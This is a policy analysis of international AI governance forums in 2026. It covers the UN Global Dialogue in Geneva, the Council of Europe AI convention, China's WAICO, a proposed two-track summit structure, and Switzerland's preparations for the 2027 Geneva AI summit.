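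The government under review writes a report on itself. UN staff prepare two more documents, one from the findings of UN bodies and one from submissions by civil society and others. Other governments then question it at a public meeting in Geneva and make recommendations. The government says which ones it supports and which it merely "notes". At the next review, it has to explain what it did about the recommendations.

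This would suit AI in some ways, because every country takes a turn, so a small state can question a large one, and civil society has a formal way to contradict its own government. Bąk and colleagues add ideas specific to AI, including a short list of priorities and named stewards from different regions who would be responsible for each.

The difficulty is again finding a standard to measure governments against. Human rights reviewers can use treaties the state has ratified, but an AI review would have to begin with declarations like New Delhi's, and a government could comply with those simply by continuing to take note. Diplomats can also go easy on friendly governments. A small ministry may find another report burdensome, though one report every five years is much less work than attending a summit every year.

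### A treaty with a reporting duty

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, has gone furthest towards making reporting a legal duty. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law requires each party to report to a conference of all the parties on how it is carrying out the treaty, first within two years of joining and then periodically.

That duty hasn't started because the treaty isn't yet in force. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The EU isn't a member, so at least four more parties must ratify, including three members.

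On a generous definition, the treaty has one signatory from the Global South, Uruguay, which signed in September 2025. A strict definition would exclude it because the World Bank classes it as a high-income country. No other Latin American country has signed, and no African country has. Armenia and Georgia are middle-income countries that UN statistics place in Asia, but both belong to the Council of Europe and few people would count them as part of the Global South.

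The treaty's 21 signatures cover 47 countries, however. The EU joined on behalf of the territory where its own treaties apply, so its signature covers its 27 member states, and the other 20 signatures cover one country each.

A legal duty can also be loose. The treaty lets parties choose how to deal with private companies. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply its principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine has said it will take "other appropriate measures". A voluntary promise with a date could be easier to check than a binding duty that leaves this much choice.

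### Binding rules or another meeting

Critics of the summits mostly want binding laws. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports Amnesty International's view that voluntary pledges can't replace enforceable regulation, which can prevent rights violations and give victims a remedy. Deccan Herald's commentary on the previous summit, *Paris Summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, calls for governments to make companies' voluntary commitments mandatory and set a deadline for binding international law.

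Defenders reply that binding texts attract fewer signatures. Ninety countries back the New Delhi declaration, while the convention has 21 signatories, or 47 countries if those the EU brings in are counted. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of legal force, because a European organisation wrote the convention and mostly European governments negotiated it.

Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru are a better test because all three helped negotiate the convention. None has signed it, but all three signed at New Delhi. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and two years later no individual state had ratified it. Parliaments are slow, but governments that readily sign a treaty may also hesitate to accept its duties.

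The other reply is that leaders who keep meeting put pressure on each other, which works faster than law. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from the British research organisation GovAI, argues that the summit series may have saved years compared with building an institution in the usual way.

The best evidence that peer pressure gets promises kept comes from companies, several of which published safety frameworks around the Paris deadline. The thresholds are evidence against it. Governments had a deadline, a named subject and a meeting where they could embarrass each other, yet the final statement didn't mention the thresholds. Peer pressure depends on someone raising the matter, and the next host had no duty to do so. The G20's high scores add little support, because most governments would have discussed AI somewhere that year without any promise.

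Amnesty's argument is strongest where a person has suffered harm. Someone in Telangana who has lost a food ration because of faulty software needs a court that can restore it. Only national law can provide that remedy, whether or not a treaty requires it, so questioning between ministers is not enough. Okolo and Raji see the African Union's non-binding AI strategy as a first step towards a binding regional instrument, so the choice between soft and hard rules may partly be about which comes first.

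The more urgent problem with promises between governments, such as sharing test data or proposing thresholds, is that no government has to report what it has done to keep them. Switzerland could ask each New Delhi signatory to send one page by spring 2027 on what it has done since signing. It could publish the replies before the summit and list the governments that didn't send one.

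## The United Nations dialogue and other forums open to all states

Switzerland will decide whom to invite to the 2027 summit and whether to ask them about earlier promises. Every member state may attend the UN Global Dialogue, whether or not it has an AI industry. This gives all governments the lowest level of inclusiveness, attendance, but does not settle who writes the text or whether anyone has to act on it.

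### What resolution 79/325 allows

The UN General Assembly set out the Dialogue's rules in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote. The United States didn't insist on a vote, although it later voted against appointing the UN Scientific Panel's members.

The resolution covers only civilian uses of AI and opens the Dialogue to governments and "all relevant stakeholders". It lists seven subjects for discussion, including safe and trustworthy systems, shortages of skills and computing power, human rights, and open-source models. The Dialogue meets alongside a larger UN conference for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York.

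The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. They choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary, the only text the resolution provides for at the first session. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society, points out that governments don't negotiate this summary, which reduces its political weight.

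The co-chairs of the second session have the harder job of holding consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the 2024 Global Digital Compact.

At that review, the General Assembly can also decide whether the Dialogue continues. The resolution calls for annual sessions but makes arrangements only for 2026 and 2027. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report that experts at a Brookings discussion in July understood the mandate to cover just one more session. The review is due in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, so the New York meeting in May 2027 could be the last.

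The resolution doesn't provide a new budget, so UN staff have to support the Dialogue within existing resources. Travel money for people from developing countries depends on donations, which the UN must make public.

### How El Salvador and Estonia prepared it

The co-chairs for 2026 were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, see the choice of two smaller countries as an attempt to move the discussion away from the Western nations that usually dominate it. Aneja and Gupta work at Digital Futures Lab, the Indian research group that helped start the Global South's testing network.

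In consultations before the session, López and Tammsaar asked what the Dialogue should discuss, how it should work, which existing projects it should build on and what it could add. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The UN found a preference for safety among most non-government groups, and the share of suggestions from Asia and Africa makes it less likely that Europeans and North Americans account for that preference.

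The co-chairs also invited governments and other participants to apply to co-chair the four thematic discussions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Session leaders can influence who speaks and which points reach the summary, so this offered outsiders a chance to shape the discussions as well as attend them.

Several civil society organisations still said they had had no chance to engage, speaking at an event organised under a participation project run by the Global Network Initiative (GNI) and CCG. GNI recorded that they described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". They also wanted to know how the UN selected contributors and used their submissions.

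### Two days in Geneva

The first session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives lower figures of more than 3,000 participants and 163 country delegations, including over 60 ministers. The higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend.

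All 193 UN members could have attended, but on either count roughly 20 to 30 did not, so Tanner and colleagues' statement that all 193 sat at the same table is not quite accurate. Even the lower count is well above the 100 or so countries at the New Delhi summit.

According to the schedule on eTrade for all, a UN-backed site about digital trade, governments had two hours on the first day for their high-level segment, and other participants then had one. In the afternoon, the discussion of AI's opportunities and wider effects ran at the same time as the one on access and capacity-building, so a government that sent a single official had to miss one of them. Speakers in the thematic discussions also had to register in advance.

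Civil society did get a place in the high-level governmental segment, the most senior part of the meeting. Raman Jit Singh Chima gave a keynote there on the second day for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of organisations that work on technology and rights in more than 60 countries. At New Delhi, by contrast, organisers had kept civil society out on the day heads of state spoke.

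### What the main powers said

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Aneja and Gupta write of an American "absence", while Tanner and colleagues describe participation "at the working level". The two accounts largely agree if "absence" means that the United States sent an official but no minister or leader.

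Roberto Viola, the European Commission official responsible for digital technology, spoke for the EU. He wanted governments to share a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU's statement also called for AI grounded in international human rights law.

China took part in a joint statement with the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. Song Haitao, one of the Chinese experts on the UN Scientific Panel, argued for his government's approach in more detail. Wang and Chen (2026), writing in Chinese for the state news agency Xinhua, report that he said countries in the Global South lack the capacity to assess AI, audit its safety and set standards. Song said that China was helping through the UN and that open-source models let poorer countries adapt AI to local needs.

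The practical argument here is good, since a ministry can adjust an open model to its own languages without asking the developer. But panel members serve in a personal capacity, and Song used a presentation of the panel's work to praise his own government's policy. Readers who want the panel to be independent might find that awkward.

### More states and weaker language on rights

The statements in Geneva are a reason to doubt that including more governments in the forums would protect human rights better. People who want wider inclusion often expect it to, because more of the countries where AI causes harm would have a say. The *EJIL: Talk!* analysis found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China, or in those by Japan, Türkiye and a group of countries that promotes cooperation on capacity-building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred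 to international human rights law.

The scholars conclude that the need for a global approach based on human rights "divides jurisdictions". This seems right about what governments chose to emphasise, but leaving human rights out of a statement is weak evidence of opposing them. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which has human rights in its title. Uruguay has signed it too. It belongs to the Group of 77, which left human rights out of its joint statement, but Uruguay included them in its own.

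A bloc of that size can only put forward wording its members will accept, so the joint statement shows what they agree on but little about what each of them thinks. A diplomat from one of these countries might add that affordable AI for clinics and schools serves people's rights to health and education, even if the statement doesn't describe it that way. But a government can widen access to AI while using it to watch its critics, and those critics couldn't cite a statement that only covers access to object to the surveillance.

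The summits' record also counts against the expectation, though not decisively. Governments affirmed human rights at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris but left them out at New Delhi, where the most countries signed. The host and the return of the United States could explain the omission equally well as the number of signatories. Resolution 79/325 supports the expectation, because it lists respect for human rights among the Dialogue's subjects and none of the UN's 193 members asked for a vote on the resolution.

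A forum open to all states can therefore adopt language on rights, but universal membership alone doesn't ensure that it will. In Geneva, many of the specific demands about rights came from civil society groups, including some based in countries whose governments didn't raise the subject. After the session, five coalitions of such groups published a joint report through the Global Network Initiative. They want governments to prohibit or suspend certain uses of AI, including mass biometric surveillance and social scoring that leads to worse treatment.

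Their list of things to ban also includes AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. This is a little surprising, because one of the five, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), had told the UN in May to ground governance in "lived realities, rather than hypothetical future risks".

For someone who cares mainly about rights, it matters a great deal who speaks for a country. Letting organisations from the countries already present propose text would probably do more for rights than bringing in the 20 or 30 governments that missed Geneva.

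### Why access is the likeliest subject for a commitment

The *EJIL: Talk!* scholars expect any agreement to centre on universal access to AI and each country's ability to set conditions on its use. This theme recurred throughout the statements and fits the UN's existing work on development. The scholars found few proposals for a forum to prevent AI from endangering peace or security.

Another advantage of access is that governments can measure it. They can check whether promised computing time or money has arrived, but they could argue for years about whether an AI system respects dignity.

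The difficulty is funding. The General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, said in Geneva that a proposed UN fund for AI would move forward in the session beginning that September, but that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Chesterman (2026), who had been the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that when governments discussed new institutions for AI at a UN summit in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

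Aneja and Gupta object more fundamentally that the Dialogue treats more AI as good in itself, which obscures who profits and whether the technology works in development projects. A health ministry that receives free access to an unreliable diagnostic tool may be worse off than one that receives nothing. Their criticism applies most strongly to schemes that only hand out tools. It applies less to training the regulators and auditors who would decide whether to use them, which is why the second half of the scholars' formula matters.

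### The co-chairs' summary

The coalitions were still sending in requests for the co-chairs' summary at the end of July, more than three weeks after the session. When López and Tammsaar published it, they described four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network reproduces:

- AI could greatly help development, provided that people weigh its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
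- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

Few governments would object to any of this, and no one could show that a government had violated it. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants called during the meeting for a move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation. The coalitions wanted the summary to name unacceptable uses of AI and adopt a precautionary approach as the baseline, but the four areas include neither.

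The co-chairs listed human rights in their summary, although the largest bloc had left them out of its statement. They could do so partly because governments didn't negotiate the summary, so no delegation could strike the point out.

That protection disappears in 2027, when governments have to agree on the "common understandings". Their agreement will give the text more weight, but it also means that a government can resist a sentence about surveillance that it dislikes. Baerbock herself said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Civil society will also have less direct influence on the text, since the consultations are between governments. The co-chairs must take other contributions into account, but the resolution doesn't require them to explain how they did so.

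### What Southern and civil society groups made of it

Three days before the session, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issued a joint statement. In the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), the two networks wrote that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" because it lets powerful companies act with impunity, and that the many summits and conversations about AI governance had failed to tackle this.

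They called on the Dialogue to end what they call AI extractivism, share duties according to each country's responsibility and means, hold companies accountable for harm, govern data fairly between countries, and invest in global public computing power. The investment is the easiest demand to turn into a numerical target. Ending extractivism would require changes to mines, data centres and labour contracts that a two-day meeting can't order.

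Both networks were also among the five coalitions behind the late-July report, which is much more positive. The coalitions praised the co-chairs and called the session an important start. They complained that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented, that human rights came up unevenly, and that other participants had few chances to deal directly with governments.

Several of their requests for New York would be easy to meet. They want help with visas, clear confirmation for people on the speaker list, and at least two weeks' notice of changes to a panel. They also asked the next co-chairs to attend the UN's Internet Governance Forum, which falls between the two sessions, and to build stronger links with the AI summits. The tone has changed since early July, which may be because the meeting went better than the networks had expected, or because the five coalitions compromised in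 order to write together.

In *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), Chima, speaking for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), told delegates that he felt "a bit uneasy". He said that governments and civil society were still working out how to govern the internet and now faced great pressure to design something new for AI. He wanted them to build on older UN processes in which governments, engineers, companies and civil society had learned to work together.

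This is sensible advice for organisations with few staff, which can't follow a new process every year. But the older forums weren't designed to deal with frontier models.

In the same week, ITU launched a second new body, a commission to widen access to AI. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Stokel-Walker reports that it has no civil society or academic members, and that critics protested in an open letter. Civil society groups could speak at the Dialogue, but they have no seat on the commission, which gives company executives a lasting role.

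### Workstreams, stewards and a reporting cycle

Shortly before the session, Bąk and colleagues proposed judging it by its follow-through. They said it should close with a small set of workstreams, a named group of stewards from different regions, a clear reporting cycle and a formal way to submit evidence from outside government. They also wanted a permanent workstream on catastrophic risks that could commission independent technical assessments. Poorer countries would then help define those risks instead of accepting the companies' definitions.

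Suppose Kenya and Brazil were the stewards of a workstream on tests in neglected languages. At the New York meeting, everyone would know to ask those two governments what had happened since the Geneva meeting. Under the present arrangement, they would have to ask all 193 governments.

None of the four areas of convergence sets up anything like this. The co-chairs may have had little choice, because the resolution lets the UN Scientific Panel create working groups as needed but gives the Dialogue no such power, and there is no money to staff them. A few governments could still start a workstream themselves and report on it in New York. The General Assembly could make it official if it extends the Dialogue's mandate.

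### The Dialogue and the four-part test

The Dialogue doesn't yet provide any of the four parts of accountability. It has set no standard that a government could fail to meet. The UN Scientific Panel reviews research about AI and must avoid prescribing policy, so it doesn't check what governments do. It does plan a brief on how well governance instruments work. A government that spoke in Geneva has no duty to explain in New York what it did afterwards, and nothing happens if it doesn't.

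Aneja and Gupta similarly write that the UN lacks the authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. They argue that another forum for discussing AI's harms adds little because researchers have already documented many of them. They want the Dialogue to separate well-established harms from questions that need more debate, and to develop clear expectations of companies and governments regarding those harms.

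The General Assembly set up the Dialogue for discussion and didn't promise enforcement. The Dialogue is also better documented than the summits. The UN has published governments' statements and the written submissions, so anyone can compare what a country says in 2027 with what it said in 2026. The common understandings could provide the missing standard for judging governments, for instance if they agreed on a sum for the AI fund and a date for paying it.

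### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile built its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Dialogue ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai.

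Besides China, the founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University (2026) lists seven more countries that signed on 31 July (Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam), which brings the total to at least 36.

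WAICO has attracted some governments that the summits didn't. Pakistan, one of the founders, had not signed at New Delhi. Togo had sent a senior representative there without signing.

It's much less clear how members will make decisions. When WAICO was still a proposal, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) published an opinion article claiming that it would give companies voting rights and admit countries in tiers. It is uncertain whether the signed agreement includes either idea. CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* describes the organization's legal form and aims, which include AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions neither votes nor a role for civil society.

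WAICO's inclusiveness would depend on those details. If companies could vote and unions or rights groups couldn't, business would have more formal power there than at any of the AI summits. Tiered membership could also leave a poor country with little influence even as a member, depending on what members in each tier are allowed to decide.

Supporters stress that WAICO could help countries without an AI industry. The CGTN article argued that three economies produce more than three-quarters of all AI patents while many developing countries lack basic computing infrastructure, and that a credible system has to address this imbalance. It also praised WAICO for setting no ideological conditions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which gave the organisation some prestige but did not make it part of the UN.

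The lack of conditions also worries opponents. The same article acknowledged that the US State Department had warned of the export of "techno-authoritarian governance". A government that uses AI to monitor dissidents would presumably find it easier to join an organisation that doesn't ask about such use.

Participants in the Brookings discussion were dismissive for another reason, calling WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models. They also said that few African countries had joined. The ten African founders are indeed under a fifth of the continent's states, but they made up 34% of WAICO's founding members, while African countries made up only 13% of the signatories at New Delhi.

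Some of the participants feared that WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, would divide the world into two camps. So far, governments don't have to choose between them. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica as a result of the partnership's June summit and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later.

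## Small groups or universal membership

Every government may attend the UN Dialogue, but the most detailed plan for the AI summits would leave decisions about the most capable systems to about fifteen countries and the EU, alongside the leading companies.

### The two-track plan

In January 2025, Velasco and colleagues proposed splitting the summits into two tracks. A core group of governments would deal with the most capable AI, including cross-border risks and differences between national rules. A wider track would bring in more countries to discuss how AI could serve the public. If a summit produced a declaration, governments would put most of their political effort into the core group's text.

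The memo suggests four criteria for joining the core group: a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over companies that build the most advanced systems, its concentration of experts, and its AI regulation, whether finished or in progress. Members would review the criteria periodically. The potential members named in the memo are Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The leading AI companies would join too, perhaps as observers if governments wanted to keep full membership for states.

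The core group would also run much of the series. Its members would choose the hosts from among themselves. Hosting would rotate between regions, with core countries in each region bidding two years ahead. A committee of core members would plan a multi-year agenda and could propose guests for the wider track. Hosts would still set the wider track's agenda and have the final say on what their own summit produced.

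For continuity, the previous, current and next hosts would plan together as a "troika", as G20 hosts do. A small permanent staff would serve each host in turn, and each host would add its own team. The memo recommends this over a fully independent secretariat, which would need long negotiations and might fall under the influence of whoever housed it. The OECD could house one, for example, but China isn't a member. Between the yearly summits, the core group would hold technical meetings, partly to check progress on earlier promises.

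In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues again recommend two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings, though their reasons have changed. In 2025 they mainly wanted to keep a young series going while other forums multiplied. After Paris and New Delhi, they worry that growing public engagement could come "at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI governance". This worry is reasonable, since the New Delhi declaration doesn't contain the word "risk".

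### Who would be left out

The memo's list of potential core members includes no African or Latin American country, and China and India are the only two from the Global South. This would leave most of the countries least able to repair the damage from a dangerous model out of the track that decides how to control such models, although the companies that build them would have a place in it.

Kenya, for example, is one of the ten founding members of the network of institutes that test AI models, but it isn't on the list. Spain and Italy are on the list, though they belong to the network only through the EU.

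The list also conflicts with the memo's own hosting plan. If only core countries can bid, a rotation between regions would have to skip Africa and Latin America. Rwanda and Chile have hosted international AI meetings, but neither could host a summit. Switzerland could not host one either, although the memo recommends neutral venues.

The list is only illustrative, so these gaps are easy to fix. Velasco and colleagues could add geographical diversity, which they mention early in the memo as a possible factor but leave out of their final suggested criteria.

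Two of the memo's thirty authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would presumably be one of the companies in the core group. The memo discloses this, and most of the other authors work at universities and non-profits. The DeepMind affiliation is a reason to look carefully at the case for including companies, but not enough reason to dismiss the plan.

Hickok and colleagues object to separate tracks on behalf of civil society. They describe a persistent disconnect between the track where governments make decisions and the one where civil society groups and academics meet. They want "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. The two-track plan would probably widen the disconnect, because its core group has places for companies but not for trade unions or patients' groups.

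### What control of the technology justifies

Defenders of a core group can reply that nothing changes until those who control the technology agree. If 150 governments voted to ban a type of model, a company in California could keep building it as long as the US government allowed it. Chesterman argues that the design of institutions can't be separated from the distribution of power. A few companies decide what to build, how fast to build it, which safeguards to use and when to release it, while states keep strong powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. An agreement without the main companies and their governments would be very hard to enforce.

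The memo adds that countries with fewer resources already take part in larger institutions that deal with AI more broadly, so they would still have a seat elsewhere if the summits were limited to a small group.

This argument is sound, but it justifies a smaller group than the one proposed. The twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have their headquarters in six countries, all of which are on the memo's list. Some of the other nine countries also have a good claim. A Dutch company makes machines that the most advanced chip factories depend on, and Britain has a leading testing institute. It's harder to see what Italy's or Spain's agreement would make possible, particularly as the EU would have its own seat. A group with room for them also has room for Brazil or Kenya.

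Control of the technology also doesn't justify letting the core group choose the hosts, since a country without a frontier developer can chair a meeting fairly.

Companies may need to agree to the rules, but that doesn't mean they should help write them. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. A company with observer status couldn't vote, but it could tell ministers that a threshold was unworkable when few others in the room had the data to dispute this. Governments could question the companies at scheduled sessions and then discuss the thresholds without them.

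Countries outside the core group may also know about dangers that its members miss. The Singapore-led joint test, for example, found weaknesses in models' safeguards in Kiswahili, which anyone with a translation tool could exploit. A core group that tested models only in its members' own languages might not notice them, so including Kenya would make the group better at finding dangers.

### Whether more signatures mean weaker promises

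The main argument against wider membership is that it weakens results. The four summits seem to support this at first. The table gives the most specific promise governments made in each text, though deciding which promise is most specific is partly a matter of judgement.

| Text | Countries that signed | Most specific promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | Cooperate on research, policies and tests for frontier AI | None |
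| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 | Identify thresholds for severe risk and develop proposals | Paris summit |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 | Start a UN dialogue and scientific panel | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 | Work towards a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity | None |

The Seoul text has the fewest signatories and contains the only deadline, while the text with the most signatories contains the vaguest promise. Size can't explain why the Seoul promise was more specific than Bletchley's, because the two groups were almost the same size. Governments also didn't keep the Seoul promise, whereas the UN dialogue and panel, which a much larger group backed at Paris, both exist.

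Each summit also had a different host, and the agenda moved from safety to what CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* calls "action", meaning the adoption of AI. American policy changed too, because Joe Biden was president during the first two summits and Donald Trump during the last two. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a report in the Times that Washington had insisted the Paris statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final statement left out existential risk but mentioned energy use and UN bodies, and the United States didn't sign. With only four summits to compare, any of these changes could explain the weaker texts as well as size can.

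A text may also attract more signatories because it is vague. The New Delhi wording was nearly final before the summit, so the ninety governments probably didn't weaken it there. They may have weakened it in earlier talks, or India may have written it loosely to attract them.

Comparing texts from the same summit is a better test, because the host and American policy are then the same. At Bletchley, the smaller group's testing plan was far more specific than the declaration, which supports the case for small groups. At Seoul, however, the ministers of 27 countries set the deadline for thresholds, while the leaders of only ten countries and the EU had signed a more general text the day before. Leaders often leave details to ministers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size either.

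The number of subjects a forum covers may matter more than the number of countries in it. Ninety governments working only on tests for biological risk might achieve more than fifteen working on seven themes. GovAI's *The AI Summit Series* argues for a clear niche, partly because declarations on different topics otherwise pile up and make it hard to track what governments agreed. Inviting more countries usually lengthens the agenda, so the effects of size and scope are easy to confuse. Velasco and colleagues themselves attribute the success of the Montreal Protocol, which every UN member has now joined, partly to its clearly defined scope.

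### Arrangements in between

Governments could reserve seats in the core group for regions. The G20 gave the African Union a permanent seat in 2023, and a core group on AI could do the same for Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. Each region would choose its own representative. But one delegate would have to speak for dozens of governments that disagree, as Nigeria and Rwanda might about a rule on open models. The African Union at least has a common AI strategy to start from.

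Rotating the host gives more countries a turn at setting the agenda, but each turn lasts only one summit, and rotation can exclude countries that can't afford to host. Velasco and colleagues discuss joint hosting as a remedy, with a richer and a poorer country sharing the costs and work, though they warn that co-hosts could deadlock. Their example of two governments organising a summit together is Seoul. Neither government was poor, so nobody has yet tried the more useful pairing of a richer and a poorer country.

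Paying for delegations to attend is the cheapest of these measures. If a flight and a hotel cost 5,000 Swiss francs per official, bringing two officials from each of sixty countries to Geneva would cost 600,000 francs. The main event will cost ten times as much, 6 million francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). This money would help governments attend and speak, but it wouldn't let them change a text that others had already finished.

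Membership could also vary with the subject. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), which summarises a consultation for the Swiss government, reports that participants wanted different coalitions for different issues. Willing countries could start on open AI infrastructure without waiting for the rest, but progress on military AI would depend on the major powers. By the same logic, setting thresholds for frontier models requires the United States and China, but other countries could test models in neglected languages without them.

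The most promising arrangement is probably a small group that has to report to a universal body. The group would publish draft thresholds, any UN member could send written questions, and the group would answer them publicly before finalizing the text. Other governments couldn't veto an agreement between the countries that control the technology, but the group would have to explain itself to them, which is one part of accountability that the summits lack.

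Velasco and colleagues already recommend regular contact with the UN, such as sharing information and aligning schedules. A reporting duty would go further, and the United States, which objects to the Dialogue, might refuse to accept one. The Dialogue may also end in 2027. A summit host could avoid both problems by collecting the questions itself and presenting the answers to whichever UN meeting was available.

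Technical meetings need a similar safeguard. If only the core group checks progress on earlier promises, most of the ninety New Delhi signatories will be absent when the group discusses their progress. Publishing the results would at least let them reply.

### What Switzerland has adopted

Switzerland became the next host by volunteering. Albert Rösti, the minister now responsible for the summit, expressed interest at the Paris summit. The Swiss Federal Council's January press release, *AI Summit 2027* (2026), said that the government had prepared its plans in close collaboration with India and that the final decision would come at the New Delhi summit. There, President Guy Parmelin confirmed Geneva as the host city and said that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Nobody has published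 the reasons for choosing either country.

The Geneva summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 has the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The summit will run back-to-back with ITU's AI for Good summit, an annual showcase for practical uses of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). This could save small delegations a second flight.

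Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, coordinates the preparations. The government has said that sponsors will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. The promise is useful for an event with a small budget, but outsiders could check it more easily if the organisers published what each sponsor paid and received.

Swiss officials have described their aims differently. Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026) reports that "stable and effective processes" for global discussions are a key priority. At the UN Dialogue in July, Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process (Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026)). But in September he told a business audience in Bern that the summit's main aim was to show that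 Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

A host that wants AI companies to invest has less reason to ask them in public about broken promises, although ministers adjust their speeches to their audience and a summit can both attract investors and improve governance. The stated aims have also become somewhat less specific about rights. In 2025, BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, said a summit would help to highlight international law and fundamental rights. The two priorities don't include either by name, although "trustworthy" and "responsible" could cover both.

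The consultation by the AI conference GenAI Zürich and the foundation ICT4Peace gives a fuller picture of what people in Switzerland wanted. It combined a roundtable of 42 invited participants on 1 April 2026 with 55 written submissions. Two Swiss ambassadors helped moderate the roundtable, so officials heard the requests directly.

Participants were frustrated with summits that produce principles but no implementation. They asked for a few practical products, such as audit templates and guides for small firms, and for a way to track results to be in place before the summit began. They also wanted the organisers to explain how they set the agenda and choose guests. Some contributors repeated civil society groups' requests on visas and travel money, and many said people from the Global South should help design the summit as well as attend it.

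GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace acknowledge that the roundtable was not a representative survey. Nearly all the participants, including staff from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, worked for an organisation in Switzerland or for a large foreign company or university. The call for the Global South to help design the summit therefore came mostly from people outside the Global South. The call may still be right, but the roundtable shows how easily a host can consult widely at home and hear little from the countries it hopes to include.

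The table compares the main proposals with what the Swiss government had announced by September 2026.

| Proposal | Swiss position |
|---|---|
| Core group with membership criteria | Not announced |
| Permanent staff who serve successive hosts | Not announced; Gianotti coordinates the work for the Swiss government |
| Past, present and next hosts plan together | Informal: prepared with India and promised to work with the UAE |
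| Follow-up system in place before the summit | General aim of "stable and effective processes" |
| Public explanation of how guests are chosen | Not announced |
| Preparatory events for different groups | Adopted, as the "Road to Geneva" |

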